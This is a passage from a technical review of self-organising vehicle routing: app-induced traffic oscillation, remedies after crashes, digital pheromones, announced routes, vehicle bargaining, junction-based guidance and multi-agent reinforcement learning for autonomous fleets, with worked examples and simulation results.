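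When the two roads are uncongested, the swings fade because cars leave a fuller road at a higher rate. If cars arrive more slowly than the two roads together can release them, both queues shrink, so by these equations the cycling ends when the jam clears. But Bianchin and Pasqualetti simulated a network of seven roads and found that cycling can also persist without a capacity limit.

They compared their model with sensor data from two parallel freeways in Southern California, the SR-60 and the I-10, on a Friday in March 2020, and judged the model consistent with the data. This is weak evidence that apps cause oscillation, because the data cover only one day and the sensors counted all cars, whether or not their drivers used an app.

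### App users and other drivers

In practice, informed drivers share the road with people who rely on experience. Storch, Schröder and Timme (2020), in *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support*, simulated 1,000 commuters on a version of Pigou's two roads. The narrow road's travel time rises with the fourth power of its traffic and equals the wide road's when the narrow road reaches capacity. All commuters learn from their own trips, and 700 of them also use an app that pools its users' travel times.

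If commuters pay only moderate attention to travel times, the app makes no difference. If they respond more sharply and the narrow road has capacity for 700 cars, the app users take most of that capacity and the others move to the wide road. App users learn about both roads every day, while everyone else learns only about the road they took, so the narrow road is already full by the time the others try it.

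The app never reduced the average travel time in these simulations, and it often increased it. The worst results came when there were far more app users than the narrow road could carry. With a capacity of 200, traffic went through a repeating cycle:

1. The narrow road is nearly empty, but the app still has bad reports about it, so its users stay away.
2. One or two users try the road anyway, and their fast trips improve the app's estimate.
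3. The next day, about 70% of app users take the road. On the model's delay curve, 490 cars on a road with a capacity of 200 take 36 times as long as they would on the wide road.
4. The app users return to the wide road, and the bad reports keep them there.

App users can't benefit from the empty road for long, because the app shares every discovery with all of them. A V2V fleet that relayed every report would have the same problem, although limited radio range might keep some discoveries local. Digital pheromones would make the first step less likely, because old marks fade.

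These are simulation results rather than theorems, and the model is a hard test for an app because only the commuters' own choices affect conditions on its roads. It leaves out crashes and closures, which are the events drivers most need to hear about.

### Remedies and their cost after an accident

The simplest remedy is to respond more slowly, but this also delays the reaction to a real accident. Suppose a crash blocks some lanes on one of the two equal roads, so that it takes 10 + 60x minutes. If nobody changes route, that road takes 40 minutes, the other takes 20, and the average is 30. At the new equilibrium, a quarter of the cars use the damaged road and every trip takes 25 minutes. The table shows how long the rule with k takes to bring the difference in travel time between the roads below 2 minutes if drivers get new information every 5 minutes.

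| k | Rounds needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 16 | 80 minutes |
| 0.01 | 7 | 35 minutes |
| 0.02 | 3 | 15 minutes |
| 0.04 | Never | – |

With k = 0.005, the crash may be gone before the traffic has adjusted to it. All four values are well below the limit of 0.1 for normal traffic, yet k = 0.04 fails because the crash has made the delay curve steeper. The damaged road then alternates between carrying no cars and carrying 80% of them, and the average trip takes almost 40 minutes, which is worse than if nobody had reacted. A designer therefore has to choose k for the worst accident the fleet might meet, and accept a slow response to all the others.

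As a remedy, Bianchin and Pasqualetti propose varying the speed of response, so that drivers react strongly only when travel times are above their equilibrium values. A vehicle could apply this rule locally, because it needs travel times only for the roads ahead, but it must also know the equilibrium values, which a crash changes. According to their explanation, the proof that the rule works assumes that a road with longer travel times also releases more cars, but a road at full capacity can't release more.

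Designers can also limit when individual vehicles reroute. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025), a vehicle must wait after rerouting before it can do so again, and it can't change its route shortly before a junction. At other times, it considers a new route only with a set probability. These limits stop vehicles from reacting in unison, but a vehicle that is still waiting when a crash happens ahead can't reroute around it until the wait ends.

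Randomness helps because it keeps the cars from all choosing the same road. If 1,000 cars each toss a coin between the two equal roads, each road will typically get within about 16 cars of 500, and their travel times will differ by about half a minute. *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas* distorted the travel times given to each simulated trip by up to 30%, and the swings between routes were much stronger without the distortion. But a coin toss doesn't depend on the crash, so it would leave half the cars on the damaged road.

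Krall and colleagues measured a similar trade-off on a simulated grid of streets, where some drivers had information and the rest chose at random. When the information was old, the network could carry more traffic if some drivers didn't have it. When it was nearly current, every reduction in the number of informed drivers made jams more likely. Averaging travel times over a longer period also helped when information was old, but did harm when it was fresh because averaging adds its own delay. A fleet would therefore need to measure the age of its data before using either remedy.

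Another approach is to give different vehicles different advice. After the crash, a central adviser could send a quarter of the drivers to the damaged road and the rest to the other. Everyone would take 25 minutes, and nobody would gain by disobeying as long as the others complied. Game theorists call such a scheme a correlated equilibrium, and *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (2026) applies the idea to several competing advisers who each serve their own drivers. In principle, a central adviser could respond to an accident in one step, but it would have to know how badly the crash had affected the road. A self-organising fleet has no such adviser. Its vehicles could each choose the damaged road with probability one quarter, but they would first have to agree on that probability.

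An adviser could also adjust the travel times that drivers see. *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (2026) identifies signals, calculated from traffic density, that guarantee a single stable equilibrium on parallel routes. The guarantee covers free-flowing traffic, so it may not hold if a crash causes a jam.

Forecasts address the cause more directly. If each car announces its route and the next car counts it before choosing, the cars on the two equal roads split almost evenly without any deliberate slowing. *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) tests a scheme of this kind on a simulated main road with a bypass. Reports from cars that had completed the route caused oscillation. A forecast that counted incoming traffic worked very well when a low-speed stretch slowed the main road. It worked less well with a stalled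 vehicle, because traffic was then close to the point where free flow breaks down and a few extra cars can change the travel time abruptly.

More recent forecasting methods have mainly reduced the amount of switching. Kinchen, Bai and Malikopoulos (2026), in *A Collision-Aware Predictive Rerouting Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, simulated crashes on three urban networks. Their method rerouted vehicles much less often than other active methods, with comparable overall efficiency, but it did not beat all of them on travel time, distance or emissions. A related method in their *Predictive Rerouting of Connected and Automated Vehicles Using Traffic and Charging Demand Forecasts* (2026) accepted 41 route changes, while two alternatives accepted 146 and 153. The method's neural network learns from past traffic, so its forecasts may be poor if a crash makes vehicles react in ways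 absent from that data.

Slower responses also give owners a reason to cheat. In the first round after the crash, with k = 0.02, the cars that stay on the damaged road take 28 minutes and those on the other road take 24. An owner who disabled the rule and switched at once would be sure of the faster trip, but if enough owners did so, their vehicles would again all turn off at the same junction. *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures* (Scherrer, Legner and Perrig, 2020) examines the same problem in computer networks, where selfish users may abandon the rules that keep traffic stable.

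## Simulations of vehicles that follow local rules

Traffic oscillates when vehicles act on old reports and don't know what other vehicles are about to do. Vehicles can address both problems without a central controller by letting old information fade and by announcing their routes. Researchers have simulated both methods, and have also tried letting vehicles near a junction bargain over who takes which road. Most of this work dates from 2006 to 2019, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 test similar rules.

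In most of these simulations, a program moves every car separately and makes it slow down and queue behind others. The researcher adds the messages and the rule for choosing a route. Many recent studies use SUMO, a free program of this type.

### Digital pheromones

An ant that finds food leaves a scent, called a pheromone, on its way back to the nest. Other ants follow the trail and strengthen it, and the scent evaporates once the food has run out. Digital pheromones work similarly on a road map, except that a strong mark usually means vehicles should stay away.

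In 2006, Ando and colleagues presented a pheromone model for predicting congestion. Narzt, Wilflingseder and colleagues used pheromone marks to reroute vehicles in *Self-organising congestion evasion strategies using ant-based pheromones* (2010). Each vehicle adds to the mark on the road it is on, so the mark shows how heavy the traffic is. *Cooperative vehicles for robust traffic congestion reduction* (Desai, Loke and Desai, 2017) describes the result as a map on which each road has a changing weight. A vehicle can run an ordinary path search on this map, with heavily marked roads counting as longer. Narzt and colleagues tested several evasion strategies in a simulator that can reproduce real city networks, and concluded that the marks made traffic organise itself.

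Unlike an ant's scent on the ground, a digital mark must be stored on a computer. That could be a server, a roadside unit or the computers in passing cars, as in the hovering data clouds that Fekete and colleagues designed.

Suppose that during a jam, connected vehicles deposit a total of 5 units a minute on a road, and 10% of the mark evaporates each minute. The mark then changes from one minute to the next as

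m(t + 1) = 0.9 · m(t) + 5

The mark levels off at 50 units, where the 10% that evaporates each minute equals the 5 units the vehicles deposit. Starting from zero, it reaches about 20 units after 5 minutes and 33 after 10. When the jam clears and the deposits stop, the mark halves in ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 minutes.

If vehicles avoid the road whenever its mark is above 25, they start about 7 minutes after the jam forms and stop about 7 minutes after it clears. If the mark evaporated faster and the threshold were still half the final level, both delays would be shorter. But faster evaporation would also make the mark depend on the last few vehicles, which is a problem if connected vehicles are rare.

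Say 20 vehicles pass per minute at random intervals and 5% of them are connected. On average one connected vehicle passes per minute, but in about 37% of minutes (e⁻¹) none does. If each one deposits 5 units, the mark still averages 50, but it now varies at random by about 23% in either direction. In general this variation, as a share of the average level, is

√[ρ / ((2 − ρ) · n)]

where ρ is the share that evaporates each minute and n is the average number of connected vehicles per minute.

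| Evaporation per minute | Time to halve after the jam clears | Random variation with 5% connected | Random variation with 50% connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 minutes | 10% | 3% |
| 5% | 13.5 minutes | 16% | 5% |
| 10% | 6.6 minutes | 23% | 7% |
| 30% | 1.9 minutes | 42% | 13% |
| 50% | 1 minute | 58% | 18% |

If half of all vehicles are connected, half of each mark could evaporate every minute and the signal would still be steadier than with 5% of vehicles connected and 10% evaporating every minute. When few vehicles are connected, the marks therefore have to last longer, so those vehicles keep avoiding roads that are already clear.

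The mark also fades if vehicles avoid the road, even if the jam is still there. In the example, it falls from 50 to 25 in 6.6 minutes, and then every vehicle with the same threshold returns at once. Giving vehicles different thresholds would spread out their return, so the first few could renew the mark if the road was still blocked.

### Forgetting too fast

Saifullah and Palmer (2025), in *Multi-Agent Coordination in Autonomous Vehicle Routing*, simulated vehicles with no memory at all. Their network had 86 junctions, 15 to 55 vehicles and either 6 or 20 temporary obstacles. A vehicle that met an obstacle broadcast its location to all the others. These are the average trip times over all the scenarios:

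| Behaviour | Average trip (seconds) |
|---|---|
| No obstacles | 19 |
| Wait at each obstacle until it clears | 36 |
| Reroute without memory | 105 |
| Reroute with a shared memory of obstacles | 33 |

Vehicles without memory got stuck in loops. A vehicle turned away from one obstacle, met another, and took the shortest route from there, which led back to the first. In the hardest case, with 55 vehicles and 20 obstacles, their trips averaged 186 seconds, compared with 55 seconds for vehicles that waited.

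The size of this effect depends a lot on the set-up. Vehicles that couldn't reroute waited at an obstacle for 10 seconds, while those that could waited 8 seconds before turning back, so rerouting saved them only 2 seconds of waiting. The study also can't show the harm of remembering obstacles for too long, because vehicles remembered every obstacle for the whole trip and most trips with memory lasted less than a minute. Driving times were constant, so crowding never slowed the detours.

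### Pheromones with learning

Sanghvi's *Pheromone-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis from Trinity College Dublin, combines pheromones with multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which many software agents learn at the same time by trial and reward. The method, PERL, divides roads into zones, each with a pheromone mark that evaporates and also spreads to the zone behind it, so that information about a blockage reaches approaching vehicles. Vehicles earn a higher reward when the marks around them are more even, which encourages them to spread out.

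Sanghvi tested PERL in SUMO on a multilane highway with changing blockages, at a single four-way junction and at several connected junctions. The baselines were SUMO's built-in driving rules, a set of handwritten rules, and multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) without communication. After a blockage on the highway, traffic recovered at least 18% faster with PERL than with any baseline. At junctions, average waiting time was at least 24% lower, and the last vehicle finished at least 13% sooner.

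The vehicles in these tests changed lanes and negotiated junctions, but they didn't choose routes. Moving to an emptier lane adds almost nothing to a car's trip, whereas a detour can add kilometres, so it is far from certain that rerouting would bring similar gains.

### Scouts and announced routes

Pheromones record only past traffic. Weyns, Holvoet and Helleboogh (2007), in *Anticipatory Vehicle Routing using Delegate Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a way to forecast how busy a road will be when a vehicle gets there, using small computers along the roads. It works as follows:

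1. The vehicle sends a software scout along each possible route. The scout travels through the network of roadside computers, much faster than a car can drive.
2. The computer for the first road estimates how long a car arriving at a given time would take. If the car would enter at 8:00 and need 3 minutes, the scout requests an estimate for 8:03 from the next computer.
3. After reaching the destination, the scout returns the results to the vehicle, which chooses a route.
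4. The vehicle sends a second message along that route, which books a place on each road for the expected time. Estimates for other vehicles now take this booking into account.
5. The vehicle keeps sending scouts, and changes its route only if another one is better by a set margin.

Bookings expire over time, much as pheromones evaporate, so a vehicle has to renew them regularly. If it changes its route or breaks down, its old bookings disappear without a cancellation message.

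Weyns and colleagues simulated a morning peak at the Leonard crossroad near Brussels, where the ring road meets a motorway. The network had 195 road segments, and 500 vehicles entered it at two points. Vehicles from one of these points could take the motorway, a short detour or a long detour. When vehicles chose routes only to minimise distance, they spent much of their trip waiting on the motorway. When they chose routes only to minimise waiting, the long detours slowed their trips. Trips were quickest when vehicles gave both equal weight.

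This is expected, because a trip consists of driving time and waiting time, and distance largely determines the driving time. The experiment shows that the mechanism can spread traffic over several routes, but not how much the bookings contributed, because the researchers didn't compare the results with those of vehicles that had only current travel times. They also didn't vary the share of vehicles taking part.

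Three years later, Claes and Holvoet (2010) stopped using bookings in *Maintaining a Distributed Symbiotic Relationship Using Delegate MultiAgent Systems*. A factory can enforce a reservation for a machine, but other cars can take up the road space a vehicle has booked. Suppose 24 vehicles a minute are heading for a road that can handle 20. If 40% of them announce their routes, the road gets about 10 bookings a minute and seems half empty. Its computer could multiply the bookings by 2.5 to allow for the other vehicles. But if only 5% took part, each announcement would have to stand for 20 vehicles, so one announcement more or less could make the road seem overloaded or empty.

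In the new design, vehicles still announce their routes, but each roadside computer runs a small simulation of its own road. The simulation uses a model of how average speed depends on the number of vehicles, and the computer can adjust this model while it is running. Vehicles choose their own routes, but they couldn't do so with V2V radio alone. Claes and Holvoet expected road-pricing schemes to pay for the roadside equipment.

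Mahajan, Hegyi and colleagues (2019), in *Design analysis of a decentralized equilibrium-routing strategy for intelligent vehicles*, studied a later version in which neural networks predict the travel time on each road. They report that Claes's simulations reached user equilibrium in city-scale networks even when only 40% of vehicles used the system. Their own tests covered three simpler networks, each with one origin and one destination, and suggested the method would work at larger scales.

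They also examined how errors build up along a route. If the predicted travel time for the first road is wrong, the vehicle requests an estimate for the second road at the wrong arrival time. Designers must set how strongly vehicles respond to differences in travel time and how often they reconsider their routes. In the theoretical models, these two settings determine whether traffic oscillates.

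The system aims for user equilibrium, so even perfect forecasts wouldn't bring traffic to the system optimum.

Recent studies have used SUMO to test rerouting based on forecasts. In *Combining Cooperative Re-Routing with Intersection Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Typaldos and Malikopoulos (2025) predicted when each road would reach the density at which congestion begins, and steered vehicles away from it before then. Total travel time fell on a realistic network, but the method isn't purely local because a higher-level controller handles routing. Kinchen and colleagues tested their method with charging-demand forecasts at five penetration rates between 5 and 45%. Vehicles travelled less distance and produced lower total emissions when none of them rerouted, so detours can increase pollution even when they relieve congestion.

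### Vehicles that bargain

Vehicles can also coordinate by exchanging data directly, without roadside computers. Fekete and colleagues hoped that cars in a jam would form a collective and eventually change how the traffic behaved, but their 2010 results covered only sharing data and recognising jams.

In CARAVAN, the method that Desai and colleagues tested, vehicles approaching a junction choose their routes together. They first exchange route preferences over V2V. Each vehicle's computer then tries a series of random changes, or "virtual deals", to an initial allocation of routes. In a deal, a vehicle might take a different route, swap routes with another vehicle, or take over another vehicle's route and move that vehicle elsewhere. The computer keeps a deal if the group's score doesn't fall. The score rises when vehicles get the routes they prefer and falls with travel time and crowding.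 After 20 attempts, the vehicles compare results and adopt the allocation with the best score. They need the radio only at the beginning and end, which suits cars that are in range of one another briefly.

In the earlier example, four drivers choose between a road that takes 2 minutes times the number of cars on it and a road that always takes 5 minutes. If all four start on the first road, their total is 32 driver-minutes. Deals that move three of them to the other road, one at a time, reduce the total to 23, then 18, then 17. Moving the fourth would raise it to 20, so the group rejects that deal. Selfish drivers would stop at 18, because the third driver to move adds a minute to their own trip. With bargaining, that driver accepts the extra minute and the group reaches the system optimum of 17.

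In another version of CARAVAN, a vehicle accepts only deals that don't make it worse off. In this example, that version would stop at 18. Desai and colleagues report that it did as well in their earlier simulations as the version that maximises the group's score, so they tested only the latter.

The main network was a scaled-down part of Melbourne with one-way, single-lane roads and ten junctions. A second network was a grid of busy streets in the city centre. Between 20 and 90 vehicles drove through these networks. In the baseline, every vehicle took the shortest path regardless of traffic. In the earlier simulations, CARAVAN reduced travel time by 21–43% when traffic was below the network's capacity and by 13–17% when it was above. Vehicles saved more time if they could negotiate early in the trip, before some of the routes had filled up. Negotiating at more junctions also helped, though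 going from six to eight changed the saving by only 1–4%.

Desai and colleagues argue that cooperation also prevents Braess's paradox, so that a new road would always help, but they didn't test this on a network where the paradox occurs. Each group bargains at its own junction, and a deal that helps one group could still send more traffic to a road that another group needs.

### Guidance computed at junctions

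Junctions can also calculate routes for drivers. Prothmann, Tomforde and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Organised Routing for Road Networks*, adapted two methods that internet routers use to find paths for data. In one, each junction sends its neighbours its travel times to destinations such as the main station. If a neighbour two minutes away is six minutes from the station, the junction records an eight-minute route through that neighbour and recommends it if no other route is faster. Electronic signs then show drivers where to turn.

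Sensors at the traffic lights count all vehicles, so this system would work even if no car had a V2V radio. It also has no central controller. But drivers with the same destination who arrive by the same road all see the same advice, and the junctions update it only every 150 seconds. If too many drivers follow it, they could congest the recommended route.

The simulated network had 27 junctions with traffic lights, 28 destinations and about 6,000 vehicles an hour. In the baseline, drivers took one of the shortest routes by distance. In a second scenario, an incident blocked a connecting road for 20 minutes.

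| Drivers who follow the advice | Average trip, normal traffic | Fuel use, normal traffic | Average trip, blocked road | Fuel use, blocked road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 378 s | – | 457 s | – |
| 12.5% | 342 s | +1.5% | 422 s | +4.3% |
| 37.5% | 312 s | −2.8% | 349 s | −5.1% |
| 75% | 305 s | −4.6% | 333 s | −8.3% |

Most of the benefit came once 37.5% of drivers followed the advice. With the other internet method, raising the share from 37.5% to 75% in normal traffic made trips one second longer. When only 12.5% of drivers followed the advice, the longer detours used more fuel than the small reduction in queues saved.

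When a road was blocked, a detour formed and later dissolved without anyone directing it. As information about travel times spread from junction to junction, drivers turned off earlier. At medium and high acceptance, trip times peaked lower than in the baseline and soon returned to normal. The gains in normal traffic came partly from the set-up, because the traffic lights were still learning their timings for the first two hours. After that, there were fewer queues to avoid.

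*Cooperative Rerouting to Redistribute the Load of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Vitale and Roncoli, 2023) also places the routing at junctions, but its system sends a complete route to each connected vehicle nearby. The system gives more weight to each vehicle's own travel time when traffic is light, and to total travel time when it is heavy. *Connected and Automated Driving* (Roncoli, 2023) illustrates the difference between these two aims with an example of two routes. Both take 26 minutes when each driver minimises their own travel time (user equilibrium). At the system optimum, which minimises total travel time, they take 24 and 27 minutes, and the total is 3.5% lower.

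The system was tested on the Sioux Falls network, a standard test case with 24 junctions and 76 roads. About 60,000 vehicles entered within ten minutes, and all of them obeyed the system. Roncoli reports less delay and more evenly spread traffic than in the baseline, but the baseline assigned vehicles to routes without spreading them out, so it was easy to beat at such high demand.

*Routing Around the Queue* (Maglaras, Boustras and colleagues, 2026) retested an older system and found much smaller gains. In this protocol, roadside units collect data on travel times and carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions from passing cars and send the cars route costs. Cars could take a direct road with two sets of traffic lights or a bypass that was 6% longer and had none. The protocol made no measurable difference in light traffic, but it reduced total CO₂ emissions by 3.28% when cars arrived at about twice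 the rate the lights could handle.

The simulation also exposed two faults that could affect any fleet relying on shared reports. The first was that the system treated a road as empty if nobody had reported on it, so it could send cars away from a good road and into a jam. Maglaras and colleagues fixed this by making the system ignore an alternative until it also had data for the road the car was planning to take. The second was that cars received new estimates about every two seconds, and a poor estimate could reverse a good decision. They fixed this by preventing a car that had taken a detour from reconsidering its route while it was still on its current road segment.

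Even with both fixes, 29 of the 63 cars initially routed along the bypass switched away from it. Emissions from this group rose by 10.4%, which cancelled over two-fifths of the saving from the cars on the direct road.

### How the gains change as more vehicles take part

The first vehicles to avoid a jam gain the most, because the detour is still empty. Suppose a crash on one of the two equal roads from the earlier example lengthens its travel time to 10 + 60x minutes, and all connected vehicles take the undamaged road. Drivers who don't know about the crash split evenly, so trips average 30 minutes if no vehicles are connected.

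| Connected share | Connected vehicles (minutes) | Other vehicles (minutes) | All vehicles (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 29 | 28.2 |
| 30% | 23 | 27 | 25.8 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 25.0 |
| 75% | 27.5 | 22.5 | 26.3 |
| 100% | 30 | – | 30.0 |

As the share of connected vehicles rises to 50%, the average trip gets shorter, but their advantage over other vehicles shrinks. Above 50%, connected vehicles take longer than other vehicles, and at 100% the average trip is as long as it was with no connected vehicles. If connected vehicles counted one another's announced routes, they could divide themselves among the routes in the right proportion and keep the average at 25 minutes.

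Claes and Holvoet describe a similar decline in 1991 simulations by Kaufman, Smith and Wunderlich, in which vehicles received traffic forecasts. As more vehicles used the forecasts, other drivers' trips became faster, but the users' average trip began to get longer.

In contrast, *Impact of Distributed Routing of Intelligent Vehicles on Urban Traffic* (Alfaseeh, Djavadian and Farooq, 2018) found that traffic kept improving as the share of connected vehicles grew in a simulation of downtown Toronto. Average speed rose and travel time fell, especially in heavy congestion. Both findings can be true, because a connected vehicle's advantage over other vehicles can shrink while traffic as a whole improves.

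The share of vehicles that must be equipped to reduce congestion depends on the network. On CARAVAN's main Melbourne network, travel time fell by 18–21% with a quarter of vehicles equipped and by 27–37% with half or more. On the city-centre grid, equipping a quarter had no effect, and trips took 22–40% longer than with all vehicles equipped. With half equipped, they still took 20–34% longer, so most of the benefit came only above 50%. It would be risky to use the 25% result from the main network as a target for a real city.

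Bargaining also requires another connected vehicle within range. On the earlier road with 20 vehicles per kilometre, a car has about 16 vehicles behind it in V2V range. If 5% of vehicles are connected, there is a 44% chance that none of those 16 is. The car could still use a fading pheromone left by an earlier vehicle, so pheromones are better suited than bargaining to roads where few vehicles are connected. Desai and colleagues also leave open whether equipped vehicles do better than unequipped ones, which matters to anyone deciding whether to buy the system.

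### Assumptions about drivers, radio and demand

Results can depend heavily on whether drivers obey. On CARAVAN's city-centre grid, trips took 15–30% longer when 40% of drivers ignored their assigned routes, and the benefit disappeared when 75% did. The researchers set these shares in advance. The tested version of CARAVAN can give a vehicle a slower route for the good of the group, and in a real fleet, drivers might become less willing to comply after a few slow detours.

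Several studies also make communication easier than it would be on the road. Saifullah and Palmer's vehicles could broadcast to the whole network, and Mahajan and colleagues assumed that every roadside computer had the latest announced routes. Maglaras and colleagues did simulate the exchange of radio messages and found that some cars kept changing routes as new estimates arrived. All their vehicles sent honest reports, though, so the results don't cover forged messages.

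The number of trips was usually fixed too. Prothmann and colleagues sent eight vehicles an hour from each origin to each destination, however long the trips took. In a real city, faster traffic might attract people who would otherwise have taken a train or travelled at another time, and their cars would take up some of the road space that rerouting had freed.

The baselines in these simulations are out of date. The largest time savings come from comparisons with drivers who take the shortest path and ignore traffic, but many drivers now use navigation apps with live travel times. Part of the simulated benefit comes from knowing where the jams are, and app users already know that. Compared with these drivers, a self-organising fleet would probably save less time than the older studies suggest.

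## Simulations of fleets that learn their routes

In the simulations of pheromones, bookings and bargaining, researchers wrote the rule that vehicles used to choose routes. Autonomous vehicles (AVs) could instead learn a rule through multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), the trial-and-reward method that Sanghvi combined with pheromones. One group, at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, has done much of the research on this approach. Its studies share software and assumptions, so they may also share weaknesses.

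Learning vehicles can fail in two ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goal, from conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. If AVs miscoordinate, everyone on the road may be worse off, and better learning or communication could help them all. In a conflict, the AVs may be learning well and still leave human drivers worse off.

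### How the experiments work

Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *RouteRL*, describe software for running these experiments. A typical run has four stages:

1. Simulated people commute. Each of them makes the same trip at the same time every day and has a few routes to choose from. They pick the route they expect to be fastest and then update their estimate for it. In a common setting, the new estimate is 80% old estimate and 20% latest trip, so a driver who expected 10 minutes and took 15 will expect 11 next time.
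2. After a few hundred days, most people have settled on a route. The program then replaces some of them with AVs, which take over their trips.
3. The AVs train for hundreds or thousands of simulated days. Each AV picks a route, the traffic simulator SUMO calculates how long the trip takes, and the AV receives a reward, such as minus its travel time. Over time it learns to favour routes that earned higher rewards.
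4. The AVs stop learning, and the researchers measure everyone's travel times, usually over 100 days.

The AVs accelerate, brake and keep their distance exactly like the human drivers, so any change in travel times comes from route choice alone. They choose a route before departure and keep it until they arrive. The experiments therefore test whether a fleet can learn to spread itself over a road network, but not whether it can react to a crash during a trip.

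Before choosing a route, an AV usually receives information about the vehicles that left earlier, such as which routes they took. Real AVs could get this from a server or from one another by V2V. In some algorithms, each AV learns only from its own experience, while others pool information from all AVs during training. In both cases, each trained AV can choose its route alone, so the fleet wouldn't need a central controller on the road.

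### Why it is hard to learn together

An AV learns which route is better by trying them on different days and comparing the rewards. This works well if nothing else changes between those days. When many AVs learn at once, each keeps changing the traffic the others are learning about. An AV might try the better route on a day when several others are experimenting and get in its way, and conclude that the route is slow.

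Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, showed how serious this problem can be with only 22 drivers and two routes. The short route has a yield sign where it meets the long one, so its drivers must give way. If everyone takes the short route, trips average 53.1 seconds, and nobody gains by switching. If everyone takes the long route, trips average 65.9 seconds, but a driver who switched alone would have to wait at the yield sign for the others to pass. Both patterns are therefore user equilibria, and the first is also the system optimum. (One sentence in the paper calls the long route optimal, but its table and figures show that the short one is.)

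A single AV found the best route with every algorithm the researchers tried. They then replaced 10 of the 22 drivers with AVs, while the other 12 kept taking the short route. The AVs trained with one of seven standard algorithms for about 8,000 simulated days:

| Vehicles on the road | Average trip for all vehicles (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Human drivers only | 53.1 |
| With AVs trained by MAPPO | 54.0 |
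| With AVs trained by IPPO | 57.4 |
| With AVs trained by QMIX | 67.0 |
| With AVs trained by VDN | 68.0 |
| With AVs trained by IQL | 68.3 |
| With AVs trained by MASAC | 69.7 |
| With AVs trained by ISAC | 71.8 |

With five of the seven algorithms, the average trip took longer than if all 22 vehicles had used the long route. The AVs split almost at random between the two routes, which kept the vehicles on the short route waiting at the yield sign.

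These five algorithms all reuse stored experience from earlier days, whereas MAPPO and IPPO learn only from recent days. Psarou and colleagues partly attribute the failure of MASAC and ISAC to this reuse, which could also have hurt the other three. Stored experience reflects how the other AVs used to behave, so an AV that learns from it has much the same problem as a driver who follows an old traffic report.

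MAPPO and IPPO needed about 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, of daily trips to learn the short route. Even with only four AVs, IQL and ISAC did not reliably find the best route.

This is miscoordination, because the AVs fail to settle on the short route even though every vehicle has a faster trip if all of them take it. Strictly speaking, their goals differ, since each AV's reward depends only on its own travel time, but those goals don't conflict here.

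### Real street maps

On a larger network, AVs have more to learn but also more ways to avoid one another. *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, built from the street maps of 28 areas around Paris and the German city of Ingolstadt. It reports results for three of these networks, with 222 to 1,035 vehicles. AVs made up 40% of the traffic and trained for 6,000 days.

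The table gives the AVs' average trip in the best of three runs. For comparison, it includes two rules that involve no learning: always taking the route that would be fastest on empty roads, and picking a route at random.

| How AVs choose | Saint-Arnoult (minutes) | Provins (minutes) | Ingolstadt (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 3.34 | 2.92 | 4.72 |
| IQL | 3.49 | 3.03 | 4.80 |
| MAPPO | 3.43 | 3.03 | 4.81 |
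| QMIX | 3.12 | 3.14 | 4.55 |
| Fastest route on empty roads | 3.01 | 2.76 | 4.37 |
| Random route | 3.58 | 3.04 | 4.81 |
| *Average trip before AVs* | *3.15* | *2.80* | *4.21* |

The empty-road rule beat every learning algorithm on all three networks. In Ingolstadt, IQL and MAPPO did no better than random choice. Only QMIX in Saint-Arnoult gave AVs shorter trips than the average before they arrived, and it did so in two of three runs. Even there, the remaining human drivers' trips grew from 3.15 to 3.25 minutes, so the average trip over all vehicles got longer. Training QMIX for 20,000 days didn't help.

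The AVs trained by MAPPO and QMIX all received the same reward, based on the fleet's average travel time, yet they did worse than the empty-road rule, which ignores traffic. Since the AVs shared a goal, this is another case of miscoordination. The rule's success also suggests that these networks weren't very congested, because on busier roads the vehicles following it would all crowd onto the same routes.

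A QMIX run for Ingolstadt, covering 1,035 vehicles and half an hour of traffic, took about 150 hours of computing. Training for a large city's rush hour would take far longer with these methods.

### Selfish, social and malicious AVs

The AVs described so far tried to shorten their own trips or their fleet's, but a designer can give them other goals by changing the reward. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of reward in a simulation of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. The simulation had 1,200 drivers, 377 of whom were replaced by AVs. Each AV had its own neural network with about 4,500 adjustable numbers, which is small enough to run on almost any car's computer, unlike a language model.

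These are the changes in average travel time for four of the rewards, compared with the time before AVs arrived:

| Goal of each AV | AVs | Human drivers | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: shorten its own trip | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Social: shorten its own trip and the average trip | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Altruistic: shorten the average trip | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Malicious: lengthen human drivers' trips | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

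The selfish AVs gained by crowding onto the best routes, and some human drivers moved to worse routes. The AVs learned successfully, and the harm to human drivers came from a conflict of interest between the two groups. The conflict was mild because the AVs gained more than the human drivers lost.

Social AVs harmed human drivers almost as much as selfish ones did, probably because their reward used the average travel time of all vehicles, which one AV barely affects. The average covered the roughly 200 vehicles that left up to five minutes before or after the AV. Suppose a route saves the AV a minute but delays the others by a total of 10 minutes. Total travel time rises by 9 minutes, but the average rises by only 2.7 seconds. An AV that gives equal weight to its own travel time and the average will still take that route, because the 60 seconds it saves outweigh the 2.7-second rise in the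 average.

The same effect may explain why the altruistic AVs made traffic worse. If an AV's choice spares other drivers 10 minutes in total, the average falls by only about 3 seconds, and the other 376 AVs can easily change it by more than that on the same day. Each AV therefore has little chance of learning whether its own choice helped. Hammond and colleagues list this problem, known as credit assignment, among the causes of miscoordination.

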